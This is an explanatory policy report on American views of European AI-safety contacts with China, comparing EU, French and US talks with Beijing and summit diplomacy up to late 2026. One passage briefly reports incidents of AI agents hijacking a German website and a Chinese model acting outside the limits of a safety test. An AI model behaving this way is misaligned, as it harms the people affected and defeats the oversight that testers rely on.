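# How US policymakers view European engagement with China on AI safety

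## What contacts on AI does Europe have with China?

American officials have said little in public specifically about European talks with China on AI safety. Most of their recorded warnings to Europe concern Chinese technology, supply chains and organisations that Beijing leads. The US government has held its own talks with the Chinese government on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden and again from September 2026 under President Trump. American views of a European safety channel therefore mostly have to be inferred, and they depend a good deal on which European contacts are involved.

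AI safety engagement means talks or joint work on preventing serious harm from AI, such as comparing how each side tests models for dangerous uses. Politicians and journalists often conflate it with buying or using Chinese AI or joining an organisation that China leads, but a government can do any one of these without the others. A Commission official can discuss AI risk in Beijing without buying Chinese AI, and a German company that downloads a Chinese model may have no contact with the Chinese government.

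Europeans can use Chinese AI without any diplomacy, because Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* cites figures from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, showing that Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. These figures are worldwide and don't show how many Europeans run the models.

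### Who speaks for Europe

No single body speaks for all of Europe on AI with China. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates trade for the 27 member states and enforces much of the EU's digital law, including parts of the AI Act, its general law on AI. Foreign policy is more divided. Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, meets the Chinese foreign minister on the union's behalf. *China* (2025), a release from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes one such meeting, the Strategic Dialogue of July 2025. But each member state also has its own foreign policy and is responsible for its own national security, and France in particular uses that freedom.

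Britain left the EU in 2020 and makes its own decisions on engaging with China. The EU and China both signed the declaration at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, while Britain and the United States did not, as MLex reported in *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025). When an American official complains about "Europe" and China, it helps to check whether the complaint is about something the EU, France or Britain did.

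### The EU–China High-level Digital Dialogue

The Commission's most senior forum with Beijing on digital policy is the High-level Digital Dialogue, which is held one level below the leaders. According to public announcements, it has met twice, in September 2020 and in Beijing in September 2023. Věra Jourová, then the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, chaired the second meeting with the Chinese vice-premier Zhang Guoqing, according to the Commission's release on the meeting.

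The two sides exchanged views on AI as one item on a long agenda, which also covered rules for online platforms, research, cross-border flows of industrial data and the safety of products sold online. The Commission presented its progress on the AI Act, then still a proposal, and stressed ethical use of AI and respect for human rights. The release mentions no joint work on testing advanced models or preventing their misuse, so this was AI safety engagement only in the limited sense that a regulator explained its planned rules to another government.

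The talks produced firmer results on other subjects. Both sides signed an action plan on unsafe consumer goods sold online and agreed to resume the ICT Dialogue, a technical-level exchange on information and communications technology that dates from 2009 and had not met since 2020. At the same meeting where they discussed AI, Commission officials explained "de-risking", their policy of reducing the EU's exposure to China in supply chains, critical infrastructure and technology. *China and EU hold talks on AI, cross-border data flow*, a Reuters report by Wang, Woo and Shen, places the meeting in the context of a dispute over Chinese subsidies for electric vehicles, which the Commission had just begun to investigate.

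### France's declaration of May 2024

France engaged with China at a higher political level and said more about risk. During Xi Jinping's state visit in May 2024, Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) that the two governments pledged effective measures against the "potential and actual risks" of AI. They also backed safe, secure and reliable systems, the protection of personal data, work through the United Nations, and rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology. They agreed to help other states, especially developing countries, defend themselves against cyber threats, including those related to AI.

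A brief from a Brussels news service supports the gist of the Chinese state media reports, which had good reason to make the declaration sound weighty. Agence Europe's *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports a pledge to foster the "development and safety" of AI and to limit the harm from its rapid growth. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024), also from Chinese state media, lists ten points. The practical ones included inviting China to the AI summit France was preparing in Paris and France to China's AI conference in Shanghai.

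This contact was at the highest level and covered safety, but its results are harder to find. The reported commitments are general, and the most easily identified follow-up is attendance at each other's conferences. Macron returned to Beijing in December 2025, nineteen months after the 2024 AI declaration. The *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), which China's foreign ministry published, gives a rough indication of what the declaration had led to. It lists the declaration among the foundations of the two presidents' cooperation, but the five points that follow deal with the UN, trade rules, the G20 and the world economy, and none contains a new commitment on AI.

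France signed the declaration only on its own behalf. Its signature does not bind the European Commission or the other 26 EU member states, any of which could make a similar declaration without EU approval.

### Later meetings, up to December 2026

The EU and China have met often since, and AI has mostly stayed at the edge of the agenda or come up in settings where nobody could commit a government:

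- **The EU–China summit, July 2025.** The EU's ambassador to China, Jorge Toledo, later summarised the leaders' agenda as trade imbalances, overcapacity, market access, supply chains, Ukraine and global security. The Brussels Times' *EU warns China dialogue is vital but not enough on key divisions* (2026) reports his speech. AI is not on the list. The two sides did agree a joint statement on climate change, so they can still write a common text where both want one.
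- **A conference in Beijing, May 2026.** The EU's delegation to China hosted it, and officials, academics and business people discussed "digital governance" among half a dozen other topics, according to EEAS's *EU Delegation to China hosts second conference on EU-China relations in Beijing* (2026). It was a public event with more than 650 people in the room.
- **A new trade and investment mechanism, June 2026.** Ministers set it up in Brussels with four working groups and met again in Beijing in October. The Xinhua report *China, EU agree to keep bilateral trade ties stable* (2026) mentions 16 points of consensus, on matters such as the trade balance, export controls, intellectual property and the World Trade Organization.
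- **A round table in Hangzhou, September 2026.** Of the 2026 meetings this one came closest to AI safety. Participants called for more cross-border cooperation on governing AI and argued that no country could handle the risks alone, as the state-run site China.org.cn reported in *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026). The hosts, though, were the two sides' economic and social councils, which bring together employers, unions and civic groups. They advise governments and cannot negotiate for them.

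### Is there a standing channel on AI safety?

There is no public record, up to December 2026, of a standing EU-China government channel devoted to AI safety or of a third round of the High-level Digital Dialogue. This is weaker evidence than a denial, because officials could be discussing AI risk at technical level without announcing it, perhaps in the revived ICT Dialogue. But governments usually publicise such talks. For example, the Council of the EU describes regular ministerial meetings with its partners Japan, South Korea, Singapore and, more recently, Canada on subjects that include AI governance.

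The most specific proposal for such a channel comes from the Chinese side. In the run-up to the fiftieth anniversary of EU–China relations in 2025, a professor of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai wrote an opinion piece for China Daily, a state newspaper. It proposed a high-level EU–China dialogue on AI governance, with regular meetings and a joint task force. It also called on the two sides to support a joint risk-assessment centre, which would test large models for security weaknesses, assess their ethics and give early warning of misuse. Such a centre would clearly be AI safety engagement, and would go further than anything the 2023 dialogue or the French declaration produced.

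The same article also recommends joint research platforms for Chinese and European companies and presents DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of low-cost models, as an opportunity for Europe. It accuses the United States of building a small, exclusive group to set AI rules and urges China and the EU to resist it together. A European official who wanted only the testing centre would have to separate it from the commercial proposals and the anti-American appeal, and an American official could easily object to the whole package.

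Europeans who appear in Chinese state media tend to ask for looser cooperation on AI. Jens Eskelund, who has led the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, argues in Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) for shared technical standards and compatible data rules, chiefly so that companies do not have to build everything twice. Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, describes technological capacity and competitiveness as common aims in China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026). Caixin's *AI and Data Offer China, EU Space to Cooperate* (2025) reports that officials and executives at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2025 described AI and digital services as a way to steady relations while trade in goods soured. Very little of this cooperation is about preventing serious harm. State outlets choose which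 Europeans to publish, so these statements are a poor guide to how much European governments support a safety channel.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it is based. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Within a month, membership had grown to 38, according to The Next Web.

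Neither Britain nor any EU member state is known to belong to WAICO, the organisation for global AI cooperation that China unveiled. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, names 37 of the 38 members. It lists Belarus, Serbia and Georgia under Europe and Russia under Asia. If the unnamed member were an EU country, that would probably have made news. Serbia and Georgia, which joined after the ceremony, are both candidates for EU membership. A commentary published on Ludovika, a Hungarian university's site, describes Serbia's signature as unsurprising given how much China has invested there.

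It is unclear whether WAICO will do any safety work. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation's purpose is international cooperation and governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The emphasis since then has been on practical partnerships and building capacity in poorer countries. In November 2026 China became the first of the 38 to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so the organisation was not yet fully running. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own and leaves open whether they will shape common standards or simply adopt China's.

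### Why Europeans hedge

Hedging means keeping ties with both Washington and Beijing to avoid depending on either. The most obvious motive is trade. EU–China trade exceeds €2 billion a day, according to Toledo, and the United States has become a less predictable trading partner. In *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*, a Straits Times article, Ng (2026) reports that uncertainty over American trade policy helped push both sides towards the June mechanism, and that the EU wants to manage relations with China without siding fully with Washington. Also in June, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on supply chains for chips and AI. At the Beijing conference in May, Erik Kurzweil, who runs the EEAS's Asia-Pacific department, said the EU sought neither confrontation with China nor decoupling from it.

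Security concerns discourage closer ties with China. Europe relies on the United States for much of its defence, and European officials worry about how Chinese models handle personal data and what values they reflect. The Tongji professor acknowledges a contradiction between Europe's wish for autonomy and its reliance on transatlantic security.

On AI itself, European leaders mostly talk about self-reliance. They held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). António Costa, the president of the European Council, called for fewer critical dependencies and for international cooperation on governing AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, described plans for seven "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) backed by about €30 billion, and estimated that Europe's wider technological sovereignty would take at least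 €500 billion. Doubts about access to American frontier models, the most capable ones, are consistent with this wish for self-reliance, since a European hospital or ministry that builds on a US company's model could lose access through a decision in Washington or California. But that connection is an inference. Costa and von der Leyen spoke in Dublin about dependence in general, and did not propose Chinese models as a solution.

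## What has Washington itself agreed with Beijing, and how does a European channel compare?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI risk, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of these agreements is a treaty, and neither government has published a way to check that the other is complying. European governments have no comparable agreements with China on nuclear decisions or incident alerts, but the gap is much smaller on AI safety in general.

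### The Geneva talks

The Geneva talks grew out of the November 2023 summit between Biden and Xi in Woodside, California. According to the American readout, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, the two leaders wanted to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer. In April 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing to hold the first meeting, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

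The American and Chinese delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security policy at the White House, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology (White House, 2024). The Chinese delegation came from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. These included the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, so Beijing sent people who deal with AI within China as well as diplomats.

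American officials kept expectations low before the AI talks with China. One told reporters that the talks would cover "risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, and would not aim at any particular deliverable, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported that the two sides planned no joint statement. Officials also stressed that American policies were not up for negotiation, according to CNBC Africa.

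Each government then published its own summary. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). PBS reported that the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. This probably referred mainly to US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Both sides still called the meeting constructive.

There is no public record of a second round before Biden left office in January 2025. The two governments next held talks on AI 28 months after Geneva, and China's commerce ministry described those talks as the first.

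### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House readout (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". On military AI more broadly, they said only that both countries should weigh the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The commitment leaves a lot open:

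- **Verification.** The readout provides for no inspections, exchange of data or other check. It's hard to see how one would work, since neither country is likely to show the other its nuclear command system.
- **The meaning of "control".** A president who spends an hour weighing the evidence has control over the decision. It is less clear whether an officer has it who gets two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.
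- **The steps around the decision.** The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the software that detects an attack or advises on a response.
- **Other military uses.** The human-control commitment does not extend to drones, cyberattacks or conventional missiles.

The statement was the first of its kind that the two countries had made together. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended it as a beginning, telling reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and build from basic principles (White House, 2024). He saw a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he didn't think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI.

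A reporter asked what had changed since a summit on military AI in Seoul two months earlier, when China declined to back a text that also dealt with nuclear weapons. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Beijing. Asked whether Trump would carry the agreement forward, he said he had no assurances.

### The 2026 US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but announced few details. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that concern about AI risk had grown in both countries after the American company Anthropic in April released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

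Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first concrete proposal on 20 September, when he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He called it "very important" to have more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, were excluded.

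On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. That same day Trump dismissed the idea of new rules, posting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Justice Department. Hours later Xi stood next to Trump and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. The two could also be compatible, since a notification channel does not limit what American companies build.

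Beijing accepted the alert channel in principle within a week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", along with a standing AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the name, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

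It is unclear whether the channel works yet. Berkowitz (2026) noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). EconoTimes (2026) reported that in mid-November the governments had still not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

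Bessent described a broader agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep human judgment in charge. Such exchanges would be AI safety engagement in the full sense, and more technical than anything either government reported from Geneva.

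The two governments had scheduled the next exchange for November. There seems to be no public report of a separate session that month. However, Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and the governments may count that meeting as the exchange.

Trump and Xi again sounded far apart on AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules and warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on something new about military AI.

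Bessent described the agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. An air-defence system that fires on its own at an incoming drone would break the first rule but probably not the second.

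On either reading, the understanding goes beyond the Lima statement, which covers human control only over nuclear decisions. But the evidence for it is weaker, because it comes from one official's interview rather than a written readout. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent also called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The administration evidently sees no contradiction in talking to China about AI risk while trying to slow China's progress.

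### Is it worth talking?

Some former American officials argue that talks are useful even without an agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" and helps Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way, so both sides may be reluctant to discuss the failures that safety talks ought to cover.

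Others hope that talks will lead to cooperation later. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks a formal agreement may be "near impossible" but also unnecessary for now, because the leaders could create political space just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), also had low expectations for the September summit, but wanted the two governments to build channels before they needed them.

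The sceptics doubt that the two sides mean the same thing by safety. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, collected predictions before the September summit from fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank:

- Kevin Allison expected "at best" a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks, since Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Communist Party.
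- Elly Rostoum saw little appetite on either side for working together on cybersecurity. She noted that little remains of the deal to stop hacking each other that the two countries made in the mid-2010s.
- James Lewis said that China had mostly not delivered on its earlier commitments, and that Xi would look for concessions at minimal cost.
- Emily Otto was more hopeful about one problem. Neither government wants to lose control of an AI that improves itself, however differently they define safety otherwise.

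Allison's best case is roughly what the summit produced. The optimists didn't expect much more, so the disagreement is mainly about how useful a hotline and a schedule of meetings are. The hacking deal is a good reason for doubt, because it was more specific than any promise the two countries have made on AI and it still didn't last. An alert channel requires less, though, because each government only has to decide, case by case, that a warning is in its own interest.

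### How the European contacts compare

The table sets the American record beside the three European contacts that came closest to AI safety.

| Contact | Parties and level | Subject | Result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | US and Chinese senior officials | Risks of advanced AI | Separate summaries, no joint text | No known second round under Biden |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Nuclear decisions and military AI | Affirmation of human control over nuclear use | Broader military understanding in November 2026, according to Bessent |
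| 2026 US–China AI dialogue | US treasury secretary and Chinese vice-premier, with both presidents' backing | AI risks, benefits and incidents | Agreement in principle on an alert channel | No public operating details |
| EU–China High-level Digital Dialogue, September 2023 | Commission vice-president and Chinese vice-premier | Digital policy, with AI as one item | Exchange of views on AI | No known third round |
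| French–Chinese declaration, May 2024 | Macron and Xi | AI risks and governance | Joint text with general pledges | Conference invitations, but no new AI commitment in the December 2025 joint statement |
| Hangzhou round table, September 2026 | EU and Chinese advisory councils | AI governance and technology | Call for more cooperation | None that binds a government |

Rank does not explain the difference, because the Commission met a Chinese vice-premier in 2023, as Bessent did in 2026. France also produced a joint text with China on AI risk in the same month that the American and Chinese delegations left Geneva without one.

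The 2026 US–China dialogue differs from the European channels mostly in its follow-up. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and planned to meet again in December, which gave their officials regular deadlines. The EU and China have held two rounds of their digital dialogue since 2020. The American talks are also narrower. Officials preparing for the next Trump–Xi meeting have to report on a specific alert channel, whereas the French declaration contains so many general pledges that neither side can easily tell whether the other has kept them.

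This advantage is recent, however. At the end of 2025, the American results column of the same table would have contained one meeting and one sentence about nuclear weapons.

### What could Europe replicate?

Talks like those in Geneva would be the easiest to copy. They require officials who understand AI risk and a Chinese government willing to meet them. The Commission has such officials because it enforces the AI Act, and Britain has them at its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

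**Nuclear decisions.** The EU has no nuclear weapons, so it couldn't make the Lima commitment itself. France and Britain could, and have already made a stronger one with the United States. In a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries promised to keep humans in control of and involved in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons, as well as the decisions themselves.

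The extra words in the 2022 text cover situations that the Lima statement does not. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president orders a strike in response. This would be consistent with the Lima commitment, because a human made the decision. Under the 2022 text, people should also have been involved in producing the warning.

In 2024 Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) reports that he said China's military had not matched the American pledge of 2022. The Lima statement has since closed part of that gap.

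Paris or London could ask Beijing to repeat the Lima sentence, but that would add little because Xi has already affirmed the principle. Asking for the 2022 wording would be more useful but harder, because China declined to back the Seoul text, which used almost the same language about informing and executing decisions. China may have objected to that language or to something else about the Seoul process, and France or Britain could try to find out by asking quietly.

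Washington seems to have little reason to object to this. The Biden administration's State Department pressed China and Russia to match the American position, so France and Britain would be asking for something the United States had sought itself. That is an inference, though, and no Trump official appears to have commented on such an approach.

**Incident alerts** would be harder to copy, because a government can only warn others about incidents it knows of, and the leading laboratories are in the United States and China, outside European governments' control. Europe should still learn of some incidents, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market to report serious ones to the Commission's AI Office, wherever the developer is based.

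Many of these reports would concern American companies. The act requires the Commission to protect confidential business information, and Washington would very likely object if details of a failure at OpenAI or Anthropic reached Beijing through Brussels. It would very likely also object if the British institute shared what it learns from early access to American companies' models.

Europeans do have a practical reason to want alerts. Welch links to AI incidents from the summer of 2026 that include OpenAI agents hijacking a German website and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot acting outside the limits of a safety test. An American or Chinese system could harm a European company, and neither country has promised to pass its bilateral warnings on to Europe.

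**What Beijing would get.** Without the laboratories, Europe would have to offer something else:

- **Test results on Chinese models.** European testers could examine a Chinese open-weight model and report dangerous weaknesses to its developer without using any American secrets. This is probably Europe's best offer.
- **Knowledge of European rules.** Chinese companies that want European customers need to know how the Commission interprets the AI Act. Beijing would value this, but much of it is help with market access rather than safety.
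- **Recognition.** A formal channel would support China's claim to be a responsible power on AI. Beijing can already get some of that from its talks with Washington.

Europe also has something Beijing wants far more, the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands restricts their sale to China. A European government could in theory offer to relax those limits in return for Chinese commitments on safety. But that would turn AI safety engagement into a bargain over technology, and it would open negotiations on export controls, which Greer kept out of Washington's own talks.

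## How has Washington responded to forums where Europe and China meet?

Washington has objected more to the rules that international AI forums might produce than to Chinese officials attending. The Biden administration signed a declaration on AI risk alongside China in 2023, then built a technical network that excluded China. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 but endorsed a looser text alongside China in New Delhi a year later. In November 2026 it did not sign a French safety declaration, and neither did China. No serving American official appears to have publicly told Europeans at any of these meetings to stop discussing AI safety with Beijing.

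### Bletchley Park, November 2023

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The invitation caused a row in his party, and his predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw it. Biden's officials don't seem to have objected publicly. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo both attended, and Raimondo spoke in the opening session, as did Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. Raimondo argued that countries in fierce competition should still look for shared solutions to global problems. She came close to endorsing China's presence, although she wasn't commenting on the British invitation itself.

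Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together on identifying the risks. The text created no obligations, so Washington gave up little by signing it alongside China.

On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group without China. The United States, the EU, France, Germany and several others agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. China had helped describe the danger but was not part of this agreement. Sunak designed this arrangement, and the Biden administration later used a similar one. Less than two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, which later took place in Geneva.

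### The network of AI safety institutes

By late 2024, several other governments had counterparts to Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. That November, the US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members were the United States, Britain, the EU, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya.

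Most of the work was technical. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had jointly tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, partly to see whether separate teams could get comparable results from the same tests. Governments and other funders also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as deepfakes.

China's absence has at least two possible explanations. Testers who check whether a model can help build a biological weapon learn things they wouldn't want to share with a rival. China also had no single official institute to send. Chinese organisations presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025, alongside the Paris summit.

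Raimondo did not rule out Chinese participation in the San Francisco meeting. Two months beforehand, she told the Associated Press that the administration was still working out which other scientists might come, and that every country should be able to agree on preventing AI from aiding bioterrorism.

France joined the network six months after Macron signed his declaration on AI with Xi. There is no public sign that the Biden administration asked France to choose between the two or treated the declaration as a problem for the network.

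### Vance's speech in Paris

Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who had co-chaired the EU–China digital dialogue in 2023, came as Xi's representative. Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States three weeks after taking office.

In *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* (The Spectator, 2025), Vance began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns, but that opportunity should take priority. Shivaram (2025), reporting for NPR, connected this position to Trump's criticism of Biden's more cautious approach.

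Vance spent more of the speech attacking European regulation. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He complained about the costs to American companies of the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its General Data Protection Regulation, which governs personal data. He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He wanted a "deregulatory flavor" at the conference, according to Fox News (2025). But he was open to international rules, and asked for ones that would foster AI instead of strangling it.

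The passage on authoritarian regimes came later, after Vance had turned to censorship and ideological bias. It has three steps:

- **The accusation.** "Hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. Some regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and spies, capture foreign data and produce propaganda, as a transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* records.
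- **The American response.** The administration would block such efforts and protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. It would work with allies to extend those protections.
- **The warning to others.** Vance told his "international friends" that partnering with such regimes never pays off in the long term. His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which he described as cheap, heavily subsidised exports. Countries that partnered with the exporters were "chaining" themselves to "an authoritarian master" that wanted to get into their information infrastructure and take it over.

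Vance did not name China or any Chinese company in the speech, so it is an inference that he meant them. Few listeners can have doubted it, though, since Chinese companies are the leading exporters of cheap cameras and Washington had spent years urging Europeans to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks.

Applying the warning to AI safety engagement requires a second, larger inference. Everything Vance described was equipment that a country buys and then depends on for years. Talks create no such dependence, though information could leak through them. Vance didn't mention AI safety talks with China, either to condemn them or to allow them, but "partnering" is broad enough that a nervous European diplomat might reasonably take it to cover them.

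### What the Paris statement contained

The signatories' statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet" set out six priorities: wider access to AI; open, ethical, safe and trustworthy systems; innovation without excessive market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and more international coordination on governance. The signatories acknowledged the earlier safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, but accepted no new duties to test advanced models or limit their use.

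The statement is a limited example of Europe and China working together on AI safety. Both signed it, and it includes safety, but preventing serious harm was a small part of the broad political declaration that the United States refused to sign.

The French presidency lists 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Some early news reports gave 61, perhaps because the list was still changing. China, India, France and Germany signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

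The Trump administration doesn't seem to have published a detailed explanation for its refusal. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign, and most observers inferred the reasons from his speech. A British government spokesperson did give reasons, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. This is nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint that there was too much worry about safety.

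### Was the refusal about China?

Some evidence supports this reading. China was a signatory, Vance warned against authoritarian regimes on the same day, and DeepSeek's cheap and capable model had shaken American technology shares two weeks earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes a widening "three-way rift" over AI, which suggests that the United States had differences with both China and Europe.

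Regulation and global governance explain more, though. Vance criticized European rules at greater length and much more directly than he criticized authoritarian regimes. Sympathetic and neutral commentators interpreted the speech the same way. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes it as a rejection of "European-style" precaution. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, interpreted the speech as putting innovation above both regulation and "international accords". Macron closed the summit by defending regulation. "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*.

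This administration would also have found the statement's wording hard to accept from anyone. The French text had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, and Trump had spent his first weeks back in office dismantling federal diversity programmes and withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. Biden's officials had signed the Bletchley Declaration with China fifteen months earlier. China signed both texts, so its signature alone can't explain why Washington accepted one and refused the other.

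The two readings overlap in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, where the administration explained why it distrusted international efforts to govern AI. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) quotes the plan's three complaints: burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct that don't fit American values, and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The passage comes under a heading about countering Chinese influence in governance bodies. So the administration dislikes global rules partly because it fears China will help write them. That objection would apply directly to a European–Chinese group that drafted technical standards, and less to one that exchanged information on dangerous capabilities, unless it went on to recommend standards.

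### New Delhi and Geneva in 2026

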